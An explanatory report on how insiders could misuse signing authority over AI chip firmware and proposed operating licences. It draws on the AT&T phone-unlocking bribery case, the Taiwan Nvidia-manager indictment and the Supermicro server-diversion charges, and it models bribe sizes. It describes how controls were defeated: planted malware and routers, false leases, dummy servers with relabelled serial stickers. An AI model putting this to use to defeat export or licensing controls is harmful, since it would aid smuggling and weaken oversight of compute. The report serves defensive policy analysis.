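# Insider threats and two-person control over AI chip signing keys

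## What signing authority over AI chips is, and how an insider could misuse it

Signing authority over an AI chip is the power to produce a digital signature that the chip will accept as an order or permission from its maker or regulator. AI chips are specialised processors, many of them Nvidia graphics processing units (GPUs), that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. These chips commonly load their firmware, the low-level software that starts and controls them, only if it carries a valid signature from the manufacturer. Several proposals would add a signed operating licence, which permits a specific chip to run for a set time or amount of work. This differs from an export licence, which is a government permit to ship controlled goods abroad and has no technical effect on the chip.

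Someone operates the signing system, someone else decides what goes into it, and a larger group writes the code. A signing insider is an employee or contractor whose legitimate access lets them produce, request, approve or influence signatures. There is no publicly known case of an insider forging an operating licence for an AI chip. As of December 2026, AI chips do not generally need one, so there would be almost nothing to forge. Evidence about how insiders misuse their access, and about what stops them, has to come from older kinds of organisation, such as telephone companies, banks, web certificate issuers and nuclear forces.

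### How a chip checks a signature

A digital signature uses two mathematically linked keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. To sign a message, the signer's computer reduces it to a short fingerprint called a hash, which changes if even one character of the message changes, and then combines the hash with the private key. In RSA, an old scheme that is still widely used, the public key consists of two numbers, N and e, and the private key is a third number, d. Ignoring padding, the signature on a message m is s = H(m)ᵈ mod N, where H(m) is the hash. Anyone with the public key can check whether sᵉ mod N equals H(m). If it does, someone used d to sign exactly this message. If the numbers are large enough, nobody has a practical way to compute d from N and e on today's computers.

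Secure boot applies this check to firmware. During manufacture, the chipmaker fixes its public key, or a hash of it, in memory that nobody can later rewrite. At power-on, a small piece of permanent code reads the firmware, checks its signature against that key and starts the chip only if the check succeeds. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that public documentation of these features is thin, but quotes Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a data-centre GPU. The brief describes a security device that authenticates the GPU's firmware before the GPU may boot. It also lists key revocation and rollback protection, which prevents the chip from loading firmware older than a set version by using a counter that can only increase.

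The chip checks a signature using only the message, the signature and the public key, so the result does not depend on why someone signed or whether they were pressured. An engineer who is paid to sign a backdoor (a hidden way around the chip's protections) produces a signature as valid as one on a release that was reviewed for months. A better signature algorithm would not change this. A designer can add requirements, for example signatures from several keys or proof that a signature appears in a public record, but these measures work by involving more people.

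Companies often keep valuable private keys in a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that takes in a hash from software and returns a signature without revealing the key. This helps a good deal against theft, but much less against misuse by an insider with valid credentials, because an HSM signs whatever a properly authenticated user submits. Preventing misuse therefore depends largely on the owner's rules for using the device, such as how many operators must present a smart card before it signs anything.

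### Petrie's operating licence, step by step

Petrie's design is specific enough to show where an insider could misuse it. It builds on offline licensing, a mechanism two groups of researchers proposed in January 2024, and aims for the simplest version that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips already sold. Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and something more robust would take six. A regulator would decide who gets a licence and sign each one. The chipmaker might deliver the licences over its existing servers, but Petrie would keep it out of licensing decisions, because a company that fears bad publicity from refusing its own customers has a conflict of interest.

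The licence is a small file with three fields: the chip's identity, a licence number and the number of clock cycles (the basic ticks of a processor) the chip may run. Petrie's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last a little under eight days at 1.5 billion cycles a second, a plausible speed for a data-centre GPU.

1. After secure boot, the chip looks in its permanent memory for a licence. It accepts one only if the identity in the file matches its own, the licence number is higher than any it has used before, the allowance is reasonable (Petrie's example of an unreasonable one is a negative number) and the signature verifies against the regulator's public key.
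2. If no licence passes, the chip reports an error, requests a licence and refuses to compute.
3. If one passes, the chip records the licence number, so that nobody can use the file twice, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 1.

These steps include no way to recall a licence. A regulator cuts a chip off by declining to issue the next licence, so one that a corrupt employee has already signed stays valid until the chip uses it up. The damage therefore depends heavily on the size of the allowance. A maximum set in the firmware would limit how much use one bad signature could authorise, but a check that rejects only negative numbers would not. Power cuts would limit the damage somewhat, since in this version the chip loses the unused part of a licence when it switches off. An insider could also use the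 numbering rule for sabotage, though Petrie does not discuss this. Once loaded, a validly signed licence with the highest possible number would make the chip reject every later one.

The regulator's public key is stored in the chip's firmware, which the chipmaker's signature protects from alteration. Anyone who can get firmware signed can therefore replace the regulator's key with another or remove the licence check. A regulator could lose control of the chips through an employee of the manufacturer, even if it guarded its own key perfectly.

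Petrie discusses insiders only briefly. To protect the regulator's key, he suggests requiring each licence to be signed by several regulators, or by a fraction of an approved group, such as two-thirds. He notes that an attacker could steal the chipmaker's key, or get an employee to introduce a backdoor or create a modified firmware version. He proposes no co-signing for firmware, so the less powerful of the two keys has the stronger safeguard. He recommends that outsiders audit the design and that the chipmaker test every release thoroughly. Testing matters because a chip can still run a flawed release that has been signed until its version counter moves past that release.

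### Four routes to a bad signature

The most direct way to misuse signing authority is to sign something without approval. An operator with access to the signing system, possibly acting alone, submits a licence or firmware image that nobody requested, and the HSM signs it. If the system records each use of the key, comparing those records with the approved requests could reveal the misuse, unless the operator can edit the records.

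An insider can get a bad request approved without access to the key. An account manager or licensing officer vouches for a customer they know to be a front, and an honest operator signs the request. Petrie notes that under his scheme a smuggler would have to file false licence applications to keep smuggled chips running. A smuggler would therefore have reason to bribe an insider who can get those applications approved. Because the signature is genuine and the paperwork is in order, an investigator has to look beyond the records to find out whether the customer exists and whether the chips are at the location listed on the form.

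An insider can also alter code before an honest colleague signs it. A developer might hide a weakness in the firmware's source code, or someone with access to the build servers might change the finished file between review and signing. This method can affect the most chips, because a firmware release can go to every chip of a model, while a licence in Petrie's design names only one. It's also the easiest kind of misuse to deny, because a deliberate flaw can look exactly like a mistake.

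An insider who copies the key makes it possible to misuse it outside the organisation. Whoever holds the copy can sign as many licences or firmware images as they like without leaving an entry in anyone's log, and the employee who took it does not need to use the signing system again. Recovery is slow. To replace a regulator's stolen key under Petrie's scheme, the chipmaker would have to issue new firmware containing a new public key and get chip owners to install it, including those who benefit from the theft. The main purpose of an HSM is to prevent this kind of copying, but the key is vulnerable when key material leaves the device, for example for backup or transfer to another site.

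### Rogue, bribed and coerced employees

A rogue employee acts on their own initiative, out of grievance or conviction, or to sell what they take. A bribed employee acts for an outsider who pays them, and a coerced employee acts under threat of violence, exposure or harm to a relative. These categories overlap, since a recruiter may start by paying an employee and later blackmail them for having taken the money.

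Controls do not work equally well against rogue, bribed and coerced insiders. Requiring a second person hinders a rogue insider, who must now confide in a colleague who may report them. A briber can pay two people, although each approach adds a chance of exposure. Personnel vetting (background checks before and during employment) may reveal debts or past offences, but someone with a clean record can still be threatened. A coerced employee may welcome a rule that makes it impossible to comply with the threat, or a discreet way to raise the alarm.

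Recruiters could also target people who do not run the signing system. In November 2026, Nvidia's board opened an independent investigation into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The case has raised questions about chip exports to China, not about signing keys. A recruited senior executive would be more likely to exploit influence over signing requests and staff than access to an HSM.

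### The controls

Dual control requires two authorized people for an action, so that neither can complete it alone. Two-person integrity also requires both people to be present throughout and able to recognize a wrong act by the other. If one operator inserts a smart card and then stops paying attention, or watches closely but can't tell good firmware from bad, the process satisfies dual control but not two-person integrity. Two-person integrity is hard to achieve for firmware because recognizing a wrong act may require understanding a large body of code.

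Separation of duties means that different people request, approve and audit an action. It's the natural defence against bad requests, and it depends on reporting lines as well as software permissions. For example, Nvidia first said that its new chief compliance officer would report to a committee of the board, but later said that the officer would report to the chief executive and the board, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's new chief compliance officer will report directly to Jensen Huang*. An officer who reports partly to the executive whose business they review is less independent than one who reports only to directors.

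Split knowledge divides a secret so that no one person knows all of it, as when two managers each hold half of the code that unlocks a backup key. A quorum, written k-of-n, is a rule that any k of n authorized people or devices must take part before a key can be used. Petrie's two-thirds of regulators is a quorum applied to several keys instead of one. Raising k makes forgery harder but blocking easier. In a 3-of-5 arrangement, an attacker needs three corrupt members to forge a signature, but three who refuse or fall ill can block every signature. In general, k members can forge and n − k + 1 can block. A threshold signature is one that k of n holders of key shares compute jointly without ever assembling the whole key, so the key can't be copied from any single place.

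These arrangements all try to prevent a bad signature. A tamper-evident log, in which a reader can detect any deleted or changed entry, helps people find one afterwards. A dishonest operator can't alter the log unnoticed, provided that somebody reads it and has something to compare it with. But a false application that an officer approved through the normal process will look like any other entry, and neither a quorum nor a log catches a backdoor that the signers failed to notice in the code.

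### What exists in December 2026

Today, a GPU with official firmware will generally run for anyone who plugs it in, without further permission. The signing authority that already matters is therefore the chipmaker's power to sign firmware. Petrie reads the H100's product brief as showing that the chip has the main hardware features his licences would need, but he could not determine how much secure memory it has free for recording used licences.

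Nvidia has built a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that monitors data-centre GPUs without controlling them. According to Nvidia (2026), the customer installs a program, whose source code is public, that sends data on each GPU to Nvidia's cloud. The software estimates location by measuring communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to an Nvidia official quoted in TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds cannot be more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. Converge Digest, a trade publication, reports that the service also checks GPU firmware cryptographically against Nvidia's certificates. This check should expose firmware that Nvidia never approved, but it would miss a backdoor inside an approved release.

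Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia no new control over its chips. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, reports that it cannot disable a GPU or change its behaviour, a choice meant to calm fears of a manufacturer's kill switch. Jacobs also doubted that the tool would do much against smuggling while customers could decline it. Nvidia has since begun to require it of some customers. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud providers in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the tool of all "neoclouds" (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States, and said the tool already covered over 100,000 GPUs. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce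 the rule or what penalties will apply, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make checks of this kind a legal duty. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require exported advanced chips to have a "chip security mechanism" for reliably verifying whether someone has illegally diverted them. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic on-site audits would count. Rehman, who disclaims any legal training, objects that owners can move incriminating chips before an inspection they expect. The toughest option is a signal from the chip itself, according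 to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it.

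The act is close to passing. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but it still has to vote on this one.

Even if it passes, the act would not create operating licences. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says an earlier draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and avoided any suggestion of mandatory kill switches. The Argentine news site Infobae, drawing on Foster's interview with MIT Technology Review, also reports that the act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off.

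Foster told the magazine that he will propose a stricter bill next year. It would require a licence to operate an advanced processor, and each processor would have to verify its licence before connecting. Reuters had earlier reported his plan for rules that would stop chips from booting unless they were properly licensed under export controls. His party takes over the House majority in January 2027.

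## Bribed AT&T staff who unlocked 1.9 million phones

Mobile carriers have long sold phones that stay restricted until the carrier releases them, and Foster's bill would create a similar power over AI chips. In the early 2010s AT&T, one of the largest American carriers, sold iPhones and other phones at a subsidy or on instalments. Locking software kept each phone on AT&T's network until the customer had met the terms of the contract. Staff at a call centre in Bothell, Washington, could submit unlock requests for customers who qualified. From 2012 to 2017 Muhammad Fahd, who lived in Karachi, bribed some of them to unlock phones for ineligible customers.

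The call-centre staff had passwords rather than cryptographic keys, and AT&T's computers acted on the requests they submitted. Their position was close to that of a licensing officer who gets a bad application approved. Fahd pleaded guilty in 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, so no trial tested the finer details, many of which come from the charges in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Second Superseding Indictment* (2018).

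### Recruitment and the first unlocks

Fahd approached an AT&T employee on Facebook in June or July 2012, using the name Frank Zhang, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*. He offered significant sums for secret unlocks and asked the employee to bring in colleagues. He paid some early recruits to identify co-workers who might take a bribe, as prosecutors explained in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited* (2019). Fahd therefore did not have to work out from Pakistan who in the office could use the money and would keep quiet. (Criminals later bribed support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange.)

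He told the recruits to communicate with him through prepaid phones and anonymous email accounts. They also set up shell companies with business bank accounts and wrote a fake invoice for every deposit so the bribes looked like payment for real services.

Businesses that sold unlocking to the public collected IMEI numbers, each of which identifies one handset, and Fahd and his partner Ghulam Jiwani sent lists of them to the insiders. The insiders logged in with their own credentials, submitted the unlock requests and reported which ones had succeeded. Each request came from inside AT&T's network under a real employee's valid login, so checking the login alone would have found nothing wrong.

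### From passwords to malware

In the spring of 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made it harder for the bribed employees to unlock phones, so Fahd hired a software developer. Prosecutors did not explain in the indictment or the sentencing announcement how the new system differed from the old one.

In April 2013 two insiders installed a program that gathered information about AT&T's computers and captured other employees' login details. Each insider received $11,000 by wire that month. The developer used this information to write a second program that unlocked phones. The insiders tested several versions, then ran the finished one while at work. It received unlock requests from a server outside the company and submitted them automatically, using the logins of the insiders and other employees.

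After AT&T's new system made it harder for bribed employees to submit unlock requests, Fahd paid the same people to let his software into its network instead. This was arguably worse for AT&T, because the software could submit requests much faster than a clerk and could use the passwords of people who had never taken a bribe.

The speed of the requests also exposed the scheme. In September 2013 AT&T noticed a surge in unlock requests, as CIO reported in *AT&T says malware secretly unlocked hundreds of thousands of phones*. The company traced many of them to two employees' logins and found that the requests had arrived within milliseconds of each other, too fast for anyone working by hand. Investigators then found the unauthorized software on both employees' computers. Several insiders left the company after investigators approached them.

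### Planted hardware

About a year later, in November 2014, Fahd began recruiting new insiders, who plugged unauthorized devices, including wireless access points, into AT&T's internal network. Like the malware, the devices used employees' logins to submit requests from outside.

Some of the earlier recruits continued to help the scheme. One man who had installed malware in April 2013 received a router from Dubai by FedEx in November 2014 and passed it to another insider to install. In August 2015 he flew to Dubai to meet Fahd and Jiwani and collect a bribe.

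The following month AT&T sued three former support specialists over the 2013 malware. Weiss (2015) reported in eWEEK that the suit also listed some 50 unidentified defendants, so AT&T evidently suspected that it had not found everyone. According to Fox News, AT&T alleged that one of the three was paid at least $20,000 and another at least $10,500, a small fraction of what prosecutors later found. If the dates in the indictment are right, Fahd's devices were on AT&T's network when the company filed the suit, and the scheme continued for another two years.

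A grand jury indicted Fahd in 2017. Police in Hong Kong arrested him in February 2018 at the request of the United States, which secured his extradition in August 2019. In September 2021 Judge Robert Lasnik sentenced him to 12 years in prison and ordered him to pay $200.6 million in restitution. Marc Sapatin, Fahd's main contact at AT&T, received 18 months, and two employees with smaller roles received probation, according to the Associated Press in *Bothell workers helped Pakistani in $200 million phone fraud*.

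### What the bribes bought

AT&T counted 1,900,033 fraudulently unlocked phones in a forensic analysis and put its loss at $201,497,430.94, or about $106 a phone. The true cost was higher because AT&T included only what customers still owed on their handsets, not the service contracts they abandoned.

| | Total | Per phone | Share of AT&T's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AT&T's loss on unpaid handsets | $201.5 million | $106.05 | 100% |
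| Fahd's known takings | at least $5.3 million | $2.79 | 2.6% |
| Bribes to three employees | $922,000 | $0.49 | 0.46% |
| Largest sum paid to one employee | $428,500 | $0.23 | 0.21% |

The indictment gives a slightly higher total for the bribes, more than $1 million, which would still be only about half of one percent of the loss. The employee who took the most in bribes received about $86,000 a year over five years.

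The bribes were small compared with the damage, but Fahd's income limited what he could pay. He could have paid the three employees more than five times as much before using up his known takings, which prosecutors calculated from limited records. GeekWire found a website offering to unlock AT&T devices for $10 to $50 each, which suggests that the trade as a whole brought in more than those takings.

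### Which controls would have stopped it

Checking each request against the customer's account would probably have prevented the most loss. AT&T's rules allowed an unlock only when the customer had met certain conditions, such as finishing the instalment plan. If the unlocking server had refused every phone with money owing, it would have blocked most of the requests that caused the loss, whether they came from a bribed employee, malware or a planted router. AT&T lost $201 million on phones with unpaid balances, so either it had no such check or the insiders could get around it. The check would have to run on a server that call-centre staff could not alter, using balances that they could not edit.

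Account matching also depends on who can grant exceptions. Richard Sherman, an account manager at a carrier that prosecutors did not name, got around a fairly thorough check by making it inapplicable. His employer normally unlocked a phone only if at least 40 days had passed since its first use on the network, the customer had paid for it in full, and other conditions were met. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Information*, the document that charged Sherman, the carrier waived these requirements for certain customers, including a technology company whose account he managed.

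*Criminal Complaint* (Pico, 2022), a Secret Service agent's sworn statement, describes how Sherman exploited the waiver. In February 2013 he requested a new billing account copied from that of one of the technology company's real affiliates. He then had colleagues change the name on it in stages to Quantive Solutions, a fake firm, while the real affiliate's tax number stayed in place. Sherman left the carrier in 2014, but Quantive kept submitting phones in bulk until 2020, and nobody reviewed them individually.

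An employee did become suspicious near the end of 2014, when Quantive was requesting unlock codes for iPhones that other customers said had never arrived. The warning went to a man who worked for both the carrier and one of Sherman's companies. He forwarded it to Quantive and later assured a colleague that the firm was a genuine affiliate. The carrier uncovered the fraud only after a tip in August 2020. In roughly the last three years, Quantive had submitted about 315,000 requests, which left the carrier with $4.4 million in unpaid balances, or $14 a request. The U.S. Department of Justice announced Sherman's guilty plea in April 2025 in *Former Employee of Telecommunications Company Admits to Wire Fraud Conspiracy*.

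An office that licensed AI chips could also be tempted to approve its largest customers in bulk. If it approved them that way, whoever kept the list of exempt customers could do more damage than an operator who signed one licence at a time.

A daily limit on each employee's unlock requests would have made the hand-submitted unlocks much less profitable. The scheme averaged roughly 35,000 unlocks a month, excluding the year between the discovery of the malware and the new recruitment. At a limit of 50 requests per working day, three employees could have submitted about 3,000 a month. Fahd would have needed more than 30 logins to maintain that average, and every extra recruit might have reported him.

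The malware weakens this defence because it captured other employees' passwords, so Fahd could have spread his requests across their accounts. A thief may not need to bribe anyone. Argishti Khudaverdyan, a former owner of a T-Mobile shop, unlocked phones with stolen employee credentials, according to the IRS's *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (2022). A limit works better if it applies to something harder to copy than a password, such as a smart card that the employee must insert.

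A second approver would have helped least if that person worked in the same office. Fahd was already paying employees to recruit their colleagues, and he had several insiders in Bothell at once. Bribing an approver too might have doubled his costs to about a dollar a phone, which he could easily afford. Choosing the approver for each request at random from another site would have been much safer for AT&T, because Fahd's long list of phones would then have gone to many people he had not recruited. Those people would still have needed to see whether the customer owed money, because otherwise they could only have confirmed that a colleague had filled in the form.

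Even an honest approver offers little protection if approving means typing a password into an infected computer, because malware that captures two passwords can supply both approvals. AT&T would have needed approvals to come from a separate device that the malware could not operate. It could also have blocked unknown equipment from its network to guard against the planted routers.

### Where phones differ from AI chips

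Fahd needed many unlocks because each one earned him little, and the volume of requests exposed the malware. An AI chip is worth far more than a phone, so a smuggler could profit from corrupt licences for a few thousand chips. Because that might look like one ordinary customer's order, a surge in requests would be a less reliable warning.

The buyers differ too. Anyone could order a phone unlock from a public website, including an investigator who wanted to trace how the scheme worked. AI chips have far fewer buyers, and those who want smuggled chips have good reason to deal privately. But a licensing office with a few large customers could examine each more closely than a carrier can examine millions of phone owners.

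A phone needs unlocking only once, but a licence under Petrie's design would expire, so a smuggler would have to keep going back to the corrupt employee. Each new licence would be another chance to catch them both. If the smuggler had a copy of the signing key, however, he could sign new licences without going back to the employee. AT&T could count the unlocked phones because all of Fahd's requests had to pass through its systems, but licences signed with a copied key could not be counted this way.

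Fahd was also a private criminal who wanted money, which he spent on $1,000-a-night hotel rooms and a $30,000 watch. He travelled to a place where police arrested him at the United States' request. A government that wanted AI chips for its military or its own AI industry would not need to profit from the bribes. It could offer an employee far more than $428,500 or threaten a relative, and it could keep the organisers where they could not be extradited.

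## Chip export controls and the value of a corrupt approval

A smuggler who wants AI chips today only has to obtain the hardware. Since 2022 the United States has required an export licence for sales of its most advanced chips to China. Nvidia and the companies that build its chips into servers also check that customers will install the servers where they promised. An employee who does these checks has influence similar to a licensing officer's, because a favourable report can release chips worth tens of millions of dollars. In August 2026 prosecutors in Taiwan accused an Nvidia manager of abusing that influence.

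### The Nvidia manager in Taiwan

The manager, whose surname is Chang, handled distribution at Nvidia's Taiwan office. On 24 August, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in northern Taiwan, indicted him and others over an order for 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, an advanced data-centre GPU. Supermicro, a Californian company, made the servers. Prosecutors allege that 74 reached Chinese customers. Taiwanese authorities seized the other 56. Prosecutors described Chang as the "core figure" in the scheme, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan indicts Nvidia manager after chip smuggling probe*. He may be the first Nvidia employee to face legal action over chip smuggling.

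Some news reports give eight defendants and others nine. According to the prosecutors' statement, as relayed by the Taipei Times (2026), eight people face charges of forgery and breach of trust (betraying the interests of someone whose affairs one manages), and a ninth faces a charge in a related case about money allegedly siphoned from a distributor.

Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese server vendor, placed the order. To buy B300 servers, it had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers, document who would use the machines and for what, and agree not to resell them, according to Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026). For orders of about eight servers or more, staff from Nvidia and Supermicro also had to inspect the site. Prosecutors say Flying Tiger got onto the list by means they have not identified. It then claimed it would install the servers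 in a Chief Telecom data centre that did not have enough electricity or bandwidth for 130 of them.

For the inspection on 10 September 2025, Chang and a Supermicro employee who is also a defendant allegedly took colleagues to the data centre without telling them that Flying Tiger had not leased enough space. UDN reports in *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿* that, according to prosecutors, Chang knew Flying Tiger was passing off a price quotation from Chief Telecom as a lease. He also allegedly hid that Flying Tiger was short of money and was paying with funds from mainland Chinese companies. Before the review was complete, he asked Nvidia to help speed up the sale.

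The joint inspection was a form of dual control, since neither company could approve a large order without the other. If the prosecutors are right, it failed because each company had an insider on the visit and their honest colleagues relied on what the insiders told them. Calling the landlord, Chief Telecom, might not have helped, because its project manager, surnamed Tsai, is also a defendant. The inspectors needed evidence that none of these people controlled, such as a lease confirmed by Chief Telecom's head office or bank records showing who was paying.

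Supermicro delivered two servers first, then two batches of 64. A second visit after the first delivery could have shown whether those two servers were in the data centre before the company released any more. Taiwanese officials, rather than Nvidia or Supermicro, caught the scheme when the group tried to send the last 56 servers to Japan. Customs demanded a permit for exporting strategic goods, and false information in the application exposed the group, according to UDN.

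Prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for Chang and three others, according to the Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026). They say Chang was responsible for "authorizing the release of the B300 GPUs". Nvidia replied that its employees "have every incentive to work diligently with customers to ensure compliance" and that it would work with the Taiwanese authorities. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia itself of wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said after the first detentions that Nvidia was rigorous in explaining the rules and that Supermicro needed to do better.

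Prosecutors have not yet proved any of this in court. By mid-November the court had held two preparatory hearings. At the second, Tsai denied any crime, compared Chief Telecom's role to a landlord's and said that customers in the industry commonly move their servers. The police are still looking for Flying Tiger's owner, whom prosecutors had not indicted when they announced the charges.

*Nine charged in Taiwan over 130 Nvidia B300 servers bound for China* (Stan, 2026) reports that prosecutors allege false paperwork, not a technical breach. No signing key was involved. The closest equivalent in a licensing system would be an honest operator signing a bad request.

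### Dummy servers and a friendly auditor

In March 2026, American prosecutors alleged diversion on a much larger scale, charging three people linked to Supermicro with conspiring to send its servers to China. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw had co-founded the company and sat on its board, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, they directed a company in Southeast Asia to buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and at least $510 million worth went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025 alone.

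Supermicro's compliance staff put holds on shipments and began audits as the customer's purchases grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Steven Chang allegedly tried to get the holds removed. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases suggesting that the customer had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

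Prosecutors say the real servers were gone by the time auditors arrived, and the group had filled rented warehouses with thousands of non-working replicas of Supermicro's machines. Sun gave one auditor photographs and videos of the replicas while the auditor was "off-site enjoying entertainment paid for" by the customer, according to the indictment, as quoted in Scannell's *Co-founder of tech company charged with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia AI*.

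The group allegedly reused some of the dummies for an inspection by the US Department of Commerce. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers, which they moved onto the dummies and their boxes. An inspector who switched on a few servers chosen at random would have found that they did not work. Making each GPU prove its identity cryptographically could also have caught working machines with the wrong labels. Neither test would help if the inspector was at a party instead of on site, or was willing to write a false report.

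The Supermicro case also shows how senior staff can defeat separation of duties. The compliance team could stop a shipment, but its holds did little if a co-founder and a general manager on the sales side could get them lifted. For the holds to work, Supermicro needed to give the power to lift them to someone whose pay and career did not depend on the sale. It also needed to choose auditors without consulting the people who managed the customer's account.

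The three defendants' cases now stand at different stages:

- Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls and conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027.
- Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that Supermicro had received a grand jury subpoena, as Rubenfeld (2026), in *Supermicro co-founder’s US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*, reported.
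- Steven Chang was still a fugitive when Sun pleaded guilty, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro. An investigation led by its independent directors found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme, though the company dismissed some employees for breaking its policies. An earlier internal investigation, in 2024, examined 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, according to Gerut (2026), *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*. Court records suggest that the alleged smuggling was going on at the time. According to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*, Singapore's government said in November 2026 that it was also investigating Supermicro and complained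 that the company's cooperation was limited, which the company disputes.

### How large a bribe could be

A buyer can afford to pay up to nv for a corrupt approval, where n is the number of chips it covers and v is the value that approval adds to each chip. The insider weighs the bribe against pF, where p is the chance of detection and F is the penalty expressed in money, including prison and the loss of a career. If both sides care only about money, they can agree on a bribe whenever nv exceeds pF.

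The Taiwanese order is a realistic size for an example. The Next Web (2026) reported that B300 servers sell in China for around $1 million each, close to double the American price. If the Chinese price is exactly double, the smuggler pays $500,000 for each server and makes a $500,000 profit, before shipping, brokers' fees and other bribes.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Servers in the order | 130 | Keelung prosecutors |
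| Chips (n) | 1,040 | Assumes eight GPUs per server |
| Price of a server in China | $1 million | The Next Web |
| Cost of a server to the smuggler | $500,000 | Assumes half the Chinese price |
| Extra value per chip (v) | $62,500 | $500,000 divided by eight |
| Chance of detection (p) | 50% | Assumption |
| Penalty (F) | $10 million | Assumption for five years in prison and a ruined career |

The buyer could pay up to $65 million, and the insider's expected penalty is $5 million, so any bribe between those figures would leave both better off. An order of ten servers would cover the $5 million. Someone facing the 20-year maximum US prison sentence might put F at $40 million, but 40 servers would still be enough.

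Figures from prosecutors in Taiwan suggest a smaller margin. According to Focus Taiwan, prosecutors say Flying Tiger's owner received more than $21.2 million from reselling the 74 servers, or about $286,000 each. If that was the whole profit, the profit on 130 servers would have covered a bribe of up to about $37 million. News reports on the indictment mention no payment to Chang, although one Supermicro manager allegedly agreed to share the proceeds with another. AT&T's bribed staff received about a sixth of Fahd's known takings, and the same share of $65 million would be about $11 million.

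If the authorities confiscate the whole bribe whenever they catch an insider, the insider keeps a bribe B only with probability 1 − p, so B must be greater than pF/(1 − p) to be worth taking. In the example, this doubles the smallest acceptable bribe to $10 million. Once the chance of detection passes about 87%, even the full $65 million is not enough. A recruiter might get around confiscation by paying a relative abroad or promising the insider a job later.

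Seizing the chips reduces the bribe that smugglers can afford to pay. At the example's prices, the smugglers would have spent $65 million on 130 servers and sold 74 of them for $74 million. Their surplus would have fallen from $65 million to $9 million, barely enough to cover the insider's expected penalty. If customs had stopped half the servers, nothing would have been left for a bribe. Smugglers who learn this will demand payment in advance, but then the Chinese customer bears the risk of seizure and should offer less.

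The chance of detection is the least certain number in the table. In November 2025, about three years after the American restrictions began, Houston-area businessman Alan Hao Hsu became the first person convicted in an AI diversion case, according to the US attorney who prosecuted him. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reports that Hsu had admitted smuggling Nvidia chips in a scheme worth $160 million. The delay before the first conviction suggests that early smugglers ran little risk, but investigations take years, and nobody knows how many schemes went undetected. The odds also differ for each participant. Customs can catch a false declaration at the border, while the employee who approved the customer may plausibly claim that the customer deceived him too.

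The model also leaves out conscience, which probably stops most people. An organisation can't rely on conscience alone, because a recruiter with millions to spend can approach many employees and needs only one or two to accept.

### Would bribery move from shippers to signers?

If chips needed operating licences, a smuggled chip would be useless until someone licensed it. Smugglers might therefore bribe the people who sign licences, or obtain a licence by fraud. They would still need customs agents and freight companies to get the hardware across a border.

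That might have meant bribing a signer, depending on the evidence the licensing office required. If the office had accepted a site report from Nvidia, Chang's alleged false report would have persuaded an honest officer to license all 130 servers, and the smugglers would have had no reason to approach the officer. Any bribes would still have gone to the salespeople and inspectors who vouch for customers.

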